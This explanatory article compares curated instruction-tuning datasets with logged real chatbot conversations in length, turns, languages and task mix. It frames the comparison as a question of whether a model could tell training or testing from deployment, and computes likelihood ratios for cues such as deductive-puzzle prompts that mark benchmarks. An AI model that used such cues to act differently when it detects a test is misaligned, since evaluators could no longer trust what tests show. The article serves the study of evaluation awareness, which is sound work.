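# Statistical differences between curated instruction-tuning datasets and logged real user conversations

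## What curated instruction data and chat logs are

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of requests and answers that people write to teach a raw language model to act as an assistant. A chat log is a record of conversations between a working chatbot and people who wanted its help, for example to draft an email or fix a bug. The two differ in length, subject and spelling, among other things. These differences matter for AI safety because a model that could tell real users apart from its training material, or from a test, could also treat them differently. If it did, its developers would learn less from testing it than they think.

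A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer a user. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on conversations formatted as a user's message followed by the reply the developers want. In LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), an early open recipe, the model is trained to predict only the chatbot's words, with the user's words as context. Often, people or models then rank alternative replies, and further training steers the model towards the better ones. Early instruction data was barely conversational. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, trace the practice to 2021, when researchers used templates to rephrase 60 existing language-processing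 datasets as instructions. A later collection covered 1,836 tasks.

### From model-written prompts to shared conversations

The cheapest way to get instructions is to have a model write them. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it generate 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for less than $500. Each record is a single exchange, and the model wrote about 300 instructions for every one written by a person.

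UltraChat, by Ding and colleagues, extends the method to 1.5 million whole conversations, with no human queries. Two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one in the role of the user. Most of the work went into writing the opening lines. For questions about the world, ChatGPT named 30 broad topics, split each into 30 to 50 subtopics, and wrote ten questions for each subtopic, then ten more for each of those questions. More questions came from the 10,000 entities that appear most often in Wikipedia. For tasks such as rewriting and summarising, the researchers took 10,000 passages from a web corpus, had ChatGPT write five instructions for each, and joined the passages to the instructions with a few fixed templates, such as "Based on the passage above, ...".

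When the simulated user was given only the conversation so far, it tended to start responding as the assistant. The researchers therefore added prompts that told it to adopt various personalities and, for writing tasks, restated the purpose of the conversation. They also deleted its "thank you"s, which they judged too polite for a realistic user. As a result of that deletion, all 1.5 million dialogues reflect one team's idea of how people talk to chatbots.

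Databricks, a data-software company, had people write its data instead. Its first Dolly model had used the Alpaca data, and customers could not use it commercially because OpenAI's terms forbid building a competing model on its output, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. The company therefore ran a contest among its 5,000 employees, which produced about 15,000 prompts with answers in eight categories, including brainstorming, classification and summarisation. Contributors were told not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia. Some categories required a passage copied from Wikipedia, and these passages sometimes still contained bracketed citation numbers. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) class these prompts as expert-written. This is perhaps generous, because the writers were staff filling a category from a short brief and a few examples, and they mostly had no use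 for the answer.

Open Assistant used more than 13,500 volunteers instead of employees. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that split each conversation into single tasks. A volunteer might write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user (the project says "prompter"), or rate and rank what others had written. Successive messages in a conversation could come from different people, so the person who wrote the user's second message might have had no interest in the first. In its guidelines, the project asked prompters to explore a diverse and challenging set of inputs. It used points and leaderboards to reward contributions that other volunteers liked, and moderators removed spam and abuse. The full release has 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations, except for 8,576 synthetic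 messages. They wrote so many opening prompts that the site had to use a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt.

ShareGPT is closest to real use. It was a website where people could post their past conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, gathered about 70,000 of them to train Vicuna. These users wanted the answers they asked for. But they shared only the conversations they thought worth showing to others, and LMSYS then dropped some inappropriate or low-quality samples and cut long conversations into pieces. Unproductive conversations were therefore less likely to be included.

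### How the two large logs came about

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M remove the owner's choice of which conversations to show. Both research groups offered a free chatbot and kept what people typed.

Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on data collection, use and sharing, and then confirm in a pop-up window that the conversation might be published. The first full release runs from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 and contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses; later additions brought the collection to 4.8 million conversations. IP addresses correspond only roughly to people, and some changed in the middle of a conversation. This made it harder to reconstruct conversations, because the server had stored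 individual turns and the researchers had to link 2.7 million of them by matching the history sent with each request. GPT-4 accounts for about 24% of the conversations, partly because its service was offline from July to October 2023, when the budget ran short.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 different models, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. The conversations come from a website that began as the demo for Vicuna and grew into Chatbot Arena, where visitors send a message to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Visitors could also pick two models to compare, or talk to just one. They consented through the site's terms of use. The site kept a regularly updated leaderboard of models to encourage people to return, and this will have shaped what they typed, because people often choose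 questions for two competing models to make one of them fail. Vicuna was the default model, and its 13-billion-parameter version alone took part in 490,712 of the conversations.

Both logs differ slightly from what the chatbots received. Zhao and colleagues used software to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from WildChat, so a message may be missing pieces. Zheng and colleagues instead tried to remove whole conversations that contained such details, and left the remaining text unchanged, including repeats and abuse.

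### Mixtures that contain real users

Developers don't always keep curated data and logs apart, which blurs the contrast between them. Early results gave them reason to train on logs. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on an early part of WildChat, with little selection, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of chatbot answers that GPT-4 grades, against 6.13 for Vicuna. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 45,000 conversations they had collected, and it scored 6.03, against 6.17 for a newer version of Vicuna. They also noted that the prompts are useful without the replies, because a stronger model can write new ones.

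Open developers now include logged user conversations in their fine-tuning data at scale. Versions of one mixture, Tulu 3, supplied the fine-tuning data for the OLMo 2 models and for variants of Llama 3, according to *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026). Its successor, Dolci Instruct, came out with the Olmo 3 models in November 2025, and researchers were still training models on it in October 2026 (*WildTrace*, 2026). According to the composition reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), 302,406 of Dolci Instruct's roughly 2.1 million fine-tuning examples (14%) come from WildChat and 7,132 (0.3%) come from Open Assistant. In the next stage, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, WildChat accounts for 30,248 of about 150,000 examples (20%). Only the user's half of a WildChat conversation comes from a person, because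 GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 generated the replies.

Developers have also started using instruction data earlier in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes adding some to midtraining, a late stretch of pretraining on selected material, because a mix with instructions and reasoning traces raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7. The developers removed the markers that show where a user's turn begins because the model otherwise repeated them in its answers. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict every word of a document. If midtraining worked the same way here, the model learned to predict the user's lines as well as the assistant's, which is a more direct way to learn what prompts look like.

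The 14 percent figure applies to one open model family. Instruction-tuning datasets are often proprietary, as Zhao and colleagues observe, so outsiders cannot count the user text in a commercial one.

### From a cue to a conclusion

Suppose a model has a conversation in front of it and must judge whether a real user is on the other side. Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the calculation:

> posterior odds of deployment = prior odds of deployment × likelihood ratio of what the model sees

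The prior odds are how much more likely deployment was than the alternative before the conversation began. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this text in deployment divided by the probability of seeing it under the alternative. As a made-up example, if a cue appears in 10% of deployed conversations and 1% of the others, its likelihood ratio is 10. A model that started at even odds moves to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. A model that started at 1 to 100 moves only to 1 to 10, or 9%. When the cue is missing, the ratio is 90% over 99%, which takes even odds down to a probability of 48%. Seeing a rare cue can therefore shift the probability much more than not seeing it.

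The ratios for several cues can be multiplied together if the cues are independent within each source, but they usually aren't. For example, a hurried typist leaves out capitals and misspells words in the same message, so multiplying the two ratios counts the effect of hurry twice.

A model can use a difference between two datasets only if some feature is more frequent in one than in the other, the difference shows within a single conversation, and the model has learned it. WildChat conversations average two and a half turns, for example, but an opening message doesn't show how many turns will follow. The third condition is the hardest to check. A statistician can compute a ratio from the two datasets that no model has learned, while a model may have learned from pretraining how people write to chatbots, regardless of what was in its instruction data.

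Mixing real prompts into the training data limits the likelihood ratio of deployment to training. If a share *w* of the training prompts has exactly the same distribution as deployed prompts, any text is at least *w* times as probable in training as in deployment, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*w*. WildChat makes up 14% of the mixture, which gives a limit of about 7 for all cues combined, no matter how skilled the model is. This bound assumes that WildChat's prompts match the traffic the finished model will receive. It does not hold where they differ, for instance when a user mentions something that happened after the log closed.

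### Training, tests and private traffic

The formula needs an alternative to deployment, and discussions of the subject often slide from one alternative to another.

Comparing training data with deployment data is a way to study whether a model can tell that its reply may be used to change it. Alpaca, Dolly and the other datasets above are directly relevant because they are training data. But they cover only part of what models are trained on, because reinforcement learning, which follows fine-tuning and rewards a model for good answers, uses its own prompts.

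A comparison of Dolly with WildChat does not show whether a model can detect that it is being graded, which is what people usually mean by evaluation awareness. That would take a comparison of tests with deployment, and Dolly is not a test. Training data and tests can overlap, though. The Olmo 3 developers found complete validation or test sets from benchmarks inside existing training collections such as Flan, which consists of benchmark questions in templates. Tests also overlap with real use. Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 WildChat conversations for a benchmark called WildBench, and Zheng and colleagues built another, Arena-Hard-200, from Chatbot Arena prompts. Because real users wrote the prompts in these benchmarks, a model cannot determine whether it is being graded by recognising a real user's wording. Some of the real users were also testing models. Zheng and colleagues report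 that most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers who came to try out the latest ones.

Comparing public logs with private traffic is a problem for researchers, not for the model. To estimate the likelihood ratio, researchers need to know how often a cue appears in deployment, but providers seldom release those conversations, so researchers use WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M instead. If a cue is twice as common in the log as in production traffic, the estimated ratio will be twice too high. The two logs themselves differ by about a factor of two on some basic counts. Zhao and colleagues found that 47% of turns in WildChat are in a language other than English, compared with 22% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

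## Length, number of turns, pasted text and languages

Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with five other datasets, and later papers reuse their counts. They measured length in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. The fourth column below is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which shows how much message length varies within a dataset.

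| Dataset | Who wrote the user's side | User tokens per turn (mean ± standard deviation) | Deviation ÷ mean | Mean turns | Turns in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | a language model | 19.67 ± 15.19 | 0.8 | 1.00 | all |
| Open Assistant | volunteers | 33.41 ± 69.89 | 2.1 | 2.34 | 56.02% |
| Dolly | Databricks staff | 110.25 ± 261.14 | 2.4 | 1.00 | all |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared a chat | 94.46 ± 626.39 | 6.6 | 3.51 | 92.35% |
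| LMSYS-Chat-1M | visitors to a free site | 69.83 ± 143.49 | 2.1 | 2.02 | 78.00% |
| WildChat | visitors to a free site | 295.58 ± 1,609.18 | 5.4 | 2.54 | 52.94% |

On average, a WildChat message is 15 times as long as an Alpaca prompt. But logs vary in length, and LMSYS-Chat-1M's messages are less than a quarter as long as WildChat's and shorter than Dolly's prompts. Open Assistant, a curated set, has more turns per conversation than LMSYS-Chat-1M and nearly the same share of English as WildChat. For Anthropic's HH, another curated set, 143 people chatted with a model. Zheng and colleagues found that their prompts average 18.9 tokens, so people can write prompts as short as those the model generated for Alpaca.

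Token counts also depend on the language. Both groups used the Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits Chinese or Russian text into more tokens than English. WildChat's mix of languages therefore makes its messages look somewhat longer than they are.

### A few very long messages

Messages in WildChat have a mean length of 296 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,609. Their lengths can't follow a bell curve, because a bell curve with those values would put 43% of the messages below zero tokens.

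Suppose 97.7% of the messages in a log are 50 tokens long and the other 2.3% are 10,800 tokens long. The mean is then 297 tokens and the standard deviation 1,611, almost the same as WildChat's, and the long messages contain 84% of all the tokens. Real lengths vary more smoothly, but the example shows that the average can be 296 tokens even when nearly all messages are only two or three sentences long. In Alpaca, by contrast, the standard deviation is smaller than the mean, so the average describes a typical prompt fairly well.

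Medians show the typical message directly, but researchers report them less often. *CASTILLO* (2025), a dataset for predicting the length of a model's reply, reports a median ShareGPT prompt of about 65 tokens. The 95th percentile is 1,400, the 99th is 2,500, and the longest prompt has 161,306. These percentiles imply a mean of at least 110 tokens, so they must come from a somewhat different set of messages than the 94-token average in the table. If the longest prompt was in both sets, that single paste accounts for about a fifth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) across ShareGPT's 330,000 turns.

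Prompts can be even shorter when researchers recruit the users. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with a model about tasks they chose themselves, and the median prompt was 13 tokens, below Alpaca's average. Participants had ten minutes per task and also wrote private notes on why they sent each message, both of which may have kept the messages short.

The published means and standard deviations also limit how common very long messages can be. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, says that at most 1/*k*² of the values lie *k* or more standard deviations from the mean. A message of 3,000 tokens is 196 standard deviations above Alpaca's mean, so at most one of the 52,002 Alpaca prompts can be that long. By the same calculation, at most 0.06% of messages can be that long in Open Assistant, 0.24% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.8% in Dolly. For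 WildChat the limit is about 10%, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 296 tokens.

Suppose the true WildChat figure is 2%. A 3,000-token message would then be strong evidence against Alpaca, with a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or more. But it would also be at least eight times as common in WildChat as in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so a model that used length to identify real users would be learning a feature of one website's traffic. The cue would also seldom apply, because nearly all the messages the model receives are short.

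### Pasted documents and code

People rarely type thousands of tokens, so most very long messages probably contain text from somewhere else. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) read 50 random conversations from WildChat and from ShareLM, a collection that users contribute to through a browser plugin. They found three recurring patterns. Some users open with a long text, such as a reading passage, and then ask questions about it. Others work through one problem with repeated feedback, such as fixing a buggy program, and others send several loosely related requests. In one conversation, the user supplies a text, asks for citations in it, and then complains twice that a reference is no good.

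Fifty conversations are too few to estimate how many messages contain pasted text. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) reports that in some conversations the first message used up the model's entire 8,192-token limit. It suggests that these users wanted a summary or a code analysis, but this is a guess based on the length. Users also can't paste more than the model accepts. The small open models that LMSYS served in 2023 generally had shorter limits than GPT-4, which may be one reason why LMSYS's message lengths are less unequal than WildChat's.

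*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough indication of how prompt length varies with the task. It contains 24,069 logged conversations with chatbots that can search the web, and GPT-4.1 sorted the prompts by what the user wanted. Requests to process a text, for example to summarise or translate it, average 85.1 words, compared with 24.7 for explanations and 16.3 for looking up a fact. Average length therefore varies by a factor of five between tasks within a single log, which is more than the difference between the average messages of Open Assistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

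Researchers who study what users ask for often leave out long messages. Before sorting LMSYS-Chat-1M into topics, Zheng and colleagues removed prompts longer than 1,536 characters, or roughly 400 tokens of English. Most pasted documents would exceed this limit, so their list of topics mainly covers typed messages rather than pasted text.

Dolly's prompts are long for a similar reason. Their average of 110 tokens makes sense only if Zhao and colleagues counted the attached Wikipedia passages as part of the prompt. Suppose the question alone is about as long as an Alpaca prompt, at 20 tokens. The passages then add the other 90. If three prompts in ten have a passage, the average passage is about 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. If the passages were all the same length, the standard deviation would be only about 140, but it is 261. The passages must therefore vary a good deal in length, or a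 few of the questions must be very long.

Pasted text alone is a poor sign of a real user, because it also appears in Dolly and in UltraChat, where web passages were attached to model-written instructions. The kind of text pasted may be more informative, but average lengths don't capture it. A Wikipedia paragraph with its citation numbers still in place would be ordinary in Dolly, whereas a real user is more likely to paste a half-finished essay or an error message from their own program.

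### How long conversations last

In WildChat, 41% of conversations have more than one turn and 3.7% have more than ten. Alpaca and Dolly contain only single exchanges, so a conversation with a second user message can't come from either. A second message is much weaker evidence against Open Assistant or ShareGPT as the source.

Counting replies instead of conversations changes the comparison and is closer to the model's task. Each conversation has one opening message, so the share of user messages that follow earlier conversation is one minus the reciprocal of the mean number of turns. This share is 61% for WildChat, even though most of its conversations stop after one exchange, and 50% for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote by taking turns on a website, falls between these two logs at 57%. The share for ShareGPT is 72%.

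Some later messages in a conversation look like opening ones. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify the follow-up messages in multi-turn conversations, and it labeled 36.4% of them as answerable without any of the earlier text. How far a conversation has progressed often can't be determined from the latest message alone.

The number of turns varies more among real services than between the two logs. Miroyan and colleagues found that only 22.4% of Search Arena conversations go beyond one turn. In *BurstGPT* (2024), a record of requests to working language-model services, just over 35% of conversations end after one request. The median is two requests, and three-quarters of conversations have four or fewer. Request lengths follow a Zipf distribution, with many short requests and steadily fewer long ones, which fits the interpretation of WildChat's average above.

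The most extreme case comes from Chai, an entertainment app where people talk to chatbot characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) counted 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The distribution also spikes at exactly 70 messages because the app limited non-paying users to 70 a day.

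These lengths follow a power law, in which raising the threshold by a fixed factor always divides the share of conversations above it by the same amount. A power law has a finite mean only if a tenfold rise in the threshold cuts the share by more than ten times, and a finite variance only if it cuts the share by more than a hundred. Here, going from 500 to 5,000 messages cuts the share twelvefold, so the mean is barely finite and the variance is infinite. A sample average would eventually settle on the true mean, but too slowly to be useful in practice. The paper slightly overstates the problem by concluding that the average would never settle. To avoid the problem, the researchers averaged only over conversations of at most 100 messages.

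Mean conversation length also exceeds the median on general-purpose chatbots. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) counted the chatbot replies that users followed with another message in English-language conversations, excluding conversations with no follow-up. Chats that people shared from ChatGPT have a mean of 7.5 such replies and a median of 3. The mean and median are 11.2 and 3 for Gemini, and 3.3 and 2 for WildChat. Gemini's mean is thus more than three times WildChat's, although their medians differ by only one reply.

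### Languages

English makes up 53% of turns in WildChat and 56% in Open Assistant. Messages in other languages are therefore only 1.07 times as common in WildChat, which logs real use, as in Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote, so a message's language is almost no evidence of which of the two it came from. The ratio is 6.2 when WildChat is compared with ShareGPT, which also records real use. It has no upper limit for Alpaca or Dolly, because the counts include only English there. How useful language is as a cue therefore depends almost entirely on which dataset a model was trained on.

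Synthetic data can be multilingual too. *ReSURE* (2025) describes M2Lingual, a set of 182,000 conversations that a language model generated by rewriting prompts into new ones. It covers 70 languages, compared with 68 in WildChat. A developer who wants Hindi or Polish instructions can have a model write them, so the range of languages in a training set mostly reflects what the developer asked for.

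The number of languages in a dataset is an unreliable statistic. Zheng and colleagues reported 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 96 in a set of only 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, while Zhao and colleagues, using different detection software, found 65 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Language detectors make mistakes on short messages, code and lists of names, and each mistake can add a language that nobody used. The share of English is more reliable because a few such errors hardly change it.

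Which languages appear besides English depends on who found the website, so Japanese messages can be common in one record of real use and unusual in another. In Search Arena, 58.3% of prompts are in English, 11.8% in Russian and 7.0% in Chinese. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers conversations that people shared by public link from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude. English accounts for 61.8% of these, Japanese for 18.0%, and no other language reaches 3%.

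Mixing languages within a message may be a better cue. Miroyan and colleagues found that more than 11% of Search Arena prompts mix languages, for example when someone asks in Russian about an English document. People who write instructions one language at a time have less reason to mix them, but checking this would require the same count on Open Assistant.

### Datasets released since 2025

These figures differ as much between older and newer releases as they do between datasets. Yan and colleagues repeated the WildChat comparison with a later release of 3.2 million conversations. The average user message had grown from 296 tokens to 1,993, and the average conversation had shrunk from 2.54 turns to 1.61. Models that accept longer inputs probably explain part of the growth. Scripts that send long, one-off requests would both lengthen messages and shorten conversations, and such template traffic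 distorts all of these averages.

Even the new average is uncertain. Miroyan and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 conversations from what appears to be the same release and found an average prompt length of 594.9, apparently in words. Chance can't explain the gap, because with a standard deviation of 8,800 tokens, the average of that many messages should fall within about 60 tokens of the true average. Part of the gap presumably comes from the difference in units, since Chinese has no spaces between words and a line of code can contain many tokens but few words.

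| Dataset | Who wrote the user's side | Conversations | Turns per conversation | User message length | Languages | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, later release | visitors to a free site | 3,199,860 | mean 1.61, median 1 | mean 1,993 tokens | 76 | Yan and colleagues |
| ShareChat | people who shared a link | 142,808 | mean 4.62, median 2 | mean 135 tokens | 95 | Yan and colleagues |
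| Search Arena | visitors to a free site | 24,069 | 22.4% have several | mean 57.1 words | 71 | Miroyan and colleagues |
| ThoughtTrace | recruited participants | 2,155 | median about 4 | median 13 tokens | – | Jin and colleagues |
| M2Lingual | a language model | 182,000 | – | – | 70 | *ReSURE* |

Jin and colleagues report a median of 8 turns for ThoughtTrace, against 2 for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but they seem to count each message as a turn, so 8 turns are about 4 exchanges. They say these longer conversations are closer to current use, in which people increasingly work with a chatbot over many turns. That may be right, but their participants had agreed to spend ten minutes on each task, whereas a visitor to a free website can leave after one answer. ShareChat's conversations are also longer than those in the logs. A likely reason is that, as with ShareGPT, people chose which conversations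 to share.

Yan and colleagues also give separate figures for each product. Messages to Perplexity, which works like a search engine, average 33.07 tokens, almost the same as Open Assistant's 33.41. On this measure, volunteers imitating users therefore match the real users of Perplexity but not those of the other products. Messages to Grok average 179 tokens with a standard deviation of 7,000, which is 39 times the mean, so a few extremely long messages must dominate the average.

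Benchmark questions also vary in length. Miroyan and colleagues compared their log of real user prompts with two benchmarks for models that search the web. SimpleQA's questions average 16.3 words, while BrowseComp's, which experts deliberately made complex, average 103.3. The real prompts average 57.1 words and cover the whole range between those two averages. A model therefore could not tell from its length alone whether a 16-word factual question came from SimpleQA or a real user.

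Synthetic training sets now also include long inputs as well as one-line prompts. *TOUMAII* (2026) contains 4.5 million generated pairs of better and worse replies for teaching models to use software tools. Each record holds a conversation history, a list of available tools and the two replies, and the lengths of these parts span several orders of magnitude. Training on such data exposes a model to many long inputs that no user typed or pasted.

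## What the prompts ask for

Measuring how common each kind of task is takes more judgement than counting tokens or turns, because someone has to choose the categories and assign each prompt to one.

### Two counts of WildChat

Zhao and colleagues classified the opening messages of 1,000 English conversations with a small model trained to reproduce GPT-4's labels. It put 61.9% of the messages under "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% under analysis and the explanation of decisions, 6.7% under coding, 6.3% under factual information and 6.1% under mathematical reasoning.

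Two Washington Post journalists sorted 458 queries from the same log and got a different breakdown. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports their figures as 21% creative writing and role-play, 18% homework help, 17% "search and other inquiries", 15% work or business and 7% coding. The two counts match on coding, but one has three times as much writing as the other.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error is about three percentage points for the first writing figure, from a sample of 1,000, and about four for the second, from a sample of 458. Differences between the categories are a more likely cause. "Assisting" could include a school essay or a business email, for which the Post had separate categories. The Post's figures for creative writing, homework and work add up to 54%. Its selection of conversations may also have changed the mix. The Post narrowed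 nearly 200,000 English conversations to nearly 40,000 for its final analysis, according to beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*

Sampling error matters more for rare tasks. In a later study of ChatGPT conversations, the Post sorted 500 by hand and gave a margin of error of 4.36 points, which aritang's *chatgpt usage* reproduces. That margin applies to a category with about half the conversations. For a category with 5%, the margin is about 1.9 points, so the true share could be from 3% to 7%, and any likelihood ratio based on the estimate could be wrong by a similar proportion.

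### Topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zheng and colleagues used an algorithm to form the categories. They took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations, extracted the opening and follow-up messages, and dropped the very short and very long ones. An embedding model turned each message into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for messages of similar meaning. The researchers then grouped the messages with k-means, an algorithm that starts with a chosen number of provisional centres, here 20. It assigns each message to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its messages, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. GPT-4 then summarised the topic of the 100 messages closest to each centre.

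Coding and software account for five of the 20 clusters. Three contain unsafe topics, mostly sexual, and the others include general knowledge, business questions and help with writing. Zheng and colleagues say that the majority of questions concern coding and software. For that to be true, the five clusters would have to average more than 10% of the messages each, more than double the 5% average across all 20, so "the largest group" may be a safer description.

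K-means assigns every message to a cluster, even if it fits badly, so a label that describes the middle of a cluster can be wrong for messages at its edges. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) lists topics from LMSYS-Chat-1M with an example message for each. "Explain 'reductive amination'", a question about a chemical reaction, appears under requests for introductions to chemical companies. A question about why we have traffic lights appears under geography, travel and culture.

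Repeated messages can also form their own cluster. Zheng and colleagues found two clusters with many prompts built on the same template, possibly sent by scripts, and they warn that the topic shares may not reflect real-world use. The cluster of requests for introductions to chemical companies appears to be one of the two, because few visitors to a chatbot demo would have reason to request them.

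LMArena, the organisation that grew out of Chatbot Arena, later analysed the same website's prompts after removing duplicates. Its *Arena Explorer* used about 52,000 distinct English prompts from the summer of 2024. The clustering algorithm looks for dense groups of at least 20 prompts, so a topic with 0.04% of the prompts can have its own cluster. This gives a better catalogue of what people ask about, but removing duplicates would give the wrong likelihood ratios, because a deployed model receives popular requests repeatedly.

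### How much the mix varies between services

The most detailed count of what users ask for covers ShareGPT conversations. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to name the subject of 94,145 pieces of conversation, summarize each in one sentence and then make up a label for the task. Three graduate students checked 100 of the labels and found none entirely wrong. But GPT-4 produced 13,783 different task labels, and the researchers merged those that meant the same, such as "cooking tips" and "recipe suggestions", so each task's final share depends on how they merged the labels.

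Miroyan and colleagues compared prompts from their search chatbots with prompts from Text Arena, the ordinary chat section of the same website. GPT-4.1 suggested differences between the two groups, and a smaller model then checked how many of 100 prompts from each group had each suggested property. The table below adds a figure from *What LLM Users Want* for private traffic.

| Source of the prompts | Coding | Writing | How they were sorted |
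|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Zhao and colleagues) | 6.7% | 61.9%, including "assisting" | small classifier, 1,000 conversations |
| WildChat (Washington Post) | 7% | 21%, creative writing and role-play | journalists, 458 queries |
| ShareGPT | 19.9% | 21.3%, all writing help | GPT-4, 94,145 pieces |
| Text Arena | 23% | 20%, creative writing | GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts |
| Search Arena | 8% | 5%, creative writing | GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts |
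| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15–25% | – | clusters of conversation summaries |

Coding is about three times as common in Text Arena as in Search Arena, and creative writing about four times, even though both are tabs on the same website. Whether a prompt is evidence of training or of deployment can even depend on which service is used for comparison. If coding makes up 10% of a training set, a coding request is evidence of deployment when compared with Text Arena, where such requests are 2.3 times as common as in training, but evidence of training when compared with WildChat, where they are only 0.67 times as common.

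### Why designed sets are more even

People who build instruction sets usually want them to cover many tasks, so they limit each task's share. In UltraChat, an extreme case, every topic had 30 to 50 subtopics with equal numbers of questions, so before filtering the largest topic could have at most 1.7 times as many questions as the smallest. Dolly's eight categories didn't have to be equal, but a task on the list was sure to get some prompts even if few customers would ask for it. Alpaca's human-written examples encouraged variety by showing the model a range of tasks to imitate.

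Nobody limits how many requests one person can add to a log. Someone who finds that a chatbot writes good product descriptions may come back for hundreds more, and each one counts as a separate conversation. WildChat averages about five conversations per IP address. If 200 of its 204,736 addresses (0.1%) had each held 500 conversations, they would have supplied almost a tenth of the log. A larger sample from the log wouldn't correct for this, because heavy users would make up the same proportion of it.

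Some of this concentration carries over to mixtures that include logs. WildChat supplies 14% of Dolci Instruct's fine-tuning examples. If the developers kept WildChat's mix of tasks and the 61.9% figure is right, help with writing makes up at least 8.7% of Dolci Instruct.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared ShareGPT with 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Question answering and text classification were the tasks of more than two-thirds of the datasets, and over 80% drew their text from Wikipedia and news. In ShareGPT, almost every user wanted the model to write something freely. Six tasks that the researchers consider neglected make up 23% of ShareGPT:

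- analysis (7.3%)
- evaluation (4%)
- discussion (3.8%)
- advice (3%)
- planning (2.7%)
- design (2.5%)

Earlier research had covered some of these request types under the same names, but with narrower tasks. A task in an analysis dataset might be to identify which of 25 risk types a financial report mentions, whereas a ShareGPT user asks for help analysing a Robert Frost poem without saying what to look for. In one planning request, a parent wants a route from London to Nice with at most five hours' driving a day and stops to charge an electric car.

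This comparison probably exaggerates the gap between real requests and instruction data because it counts each dataset once, regardless of size, and most of these datasets were not written to train chatbots. They resemble the early template-based instruction sets much more than Open Assistant, whose volunteers could ask for whatever they liked.

To look for overlap between the instruction sets and the logs, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small Llama 2 model on each dataset's opening prompts, then measured how well each copy predicted the opening prompts of the other datasets. The WildChat copy predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT better than any copy except those trained on those two sets, and it came close to the best scores on Alpaca and Dolly. WildChat's size may have helped, since it is many times larger than Alpaca or Dolly, and the test doesn't separate similarity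 in wording from similarity in subject matter. Still, the results suggest that most requests in a curated set resemble some requests in a large log, so a typical Dolly request could also have come from a real user.

### What one request can reveal

A difference in the overall mix helps a model identify a prompt's source only if individual requests carry enough evidence. One test compares WildChat with a hypothetical designed set of six equally common kinds of task, using equal numbers of prompts from each source. If the six kinds are Zhao and colleagues' five categories plus a remainder, the best rule is to guess "WildChat" for a writing request and "designed set" for anything else, which is right 73% of the time. If they are the Post's five categories plus a remainder, the best rule is right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The log is the same in both cases, and most of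 the apparent evidence in the first comes from the broad writing category.

Researchers can easily tell two datasets apart because evidence from many prompts adds up. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favour of WildChat takes about 90 unrelated prompts on average with the Post's categories, and about nine with Zhao and colleagues' categories. Messages from the same conversation add less evidence because they are usually related. For example, a user who asks for a short story and then for four revisions has chosen only one task.

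A task is better evidence of a prompt's source when one of the sources rarely contains it. Miroyan and colleagues' comparison of real search prompts with two benchmarks, SimpleQA and BrowseComp, has several examples. These are relevant to whether a model can recognise a test, not to whether it can recognise its training data. The ratios in the table are calculated from the published shares.

| Property of the prompt | Real prompts | Benchmark | If present | If absent |
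|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses a deductive puzzle | 3% | BrowseComp, 80% | 27 to 1 for the test | 5 to 1 for a real user |
| Limits the answer by time or place | 25% | BrowseComp, 99% | 4 to 1 for the test | 75 to 1 for a real user |
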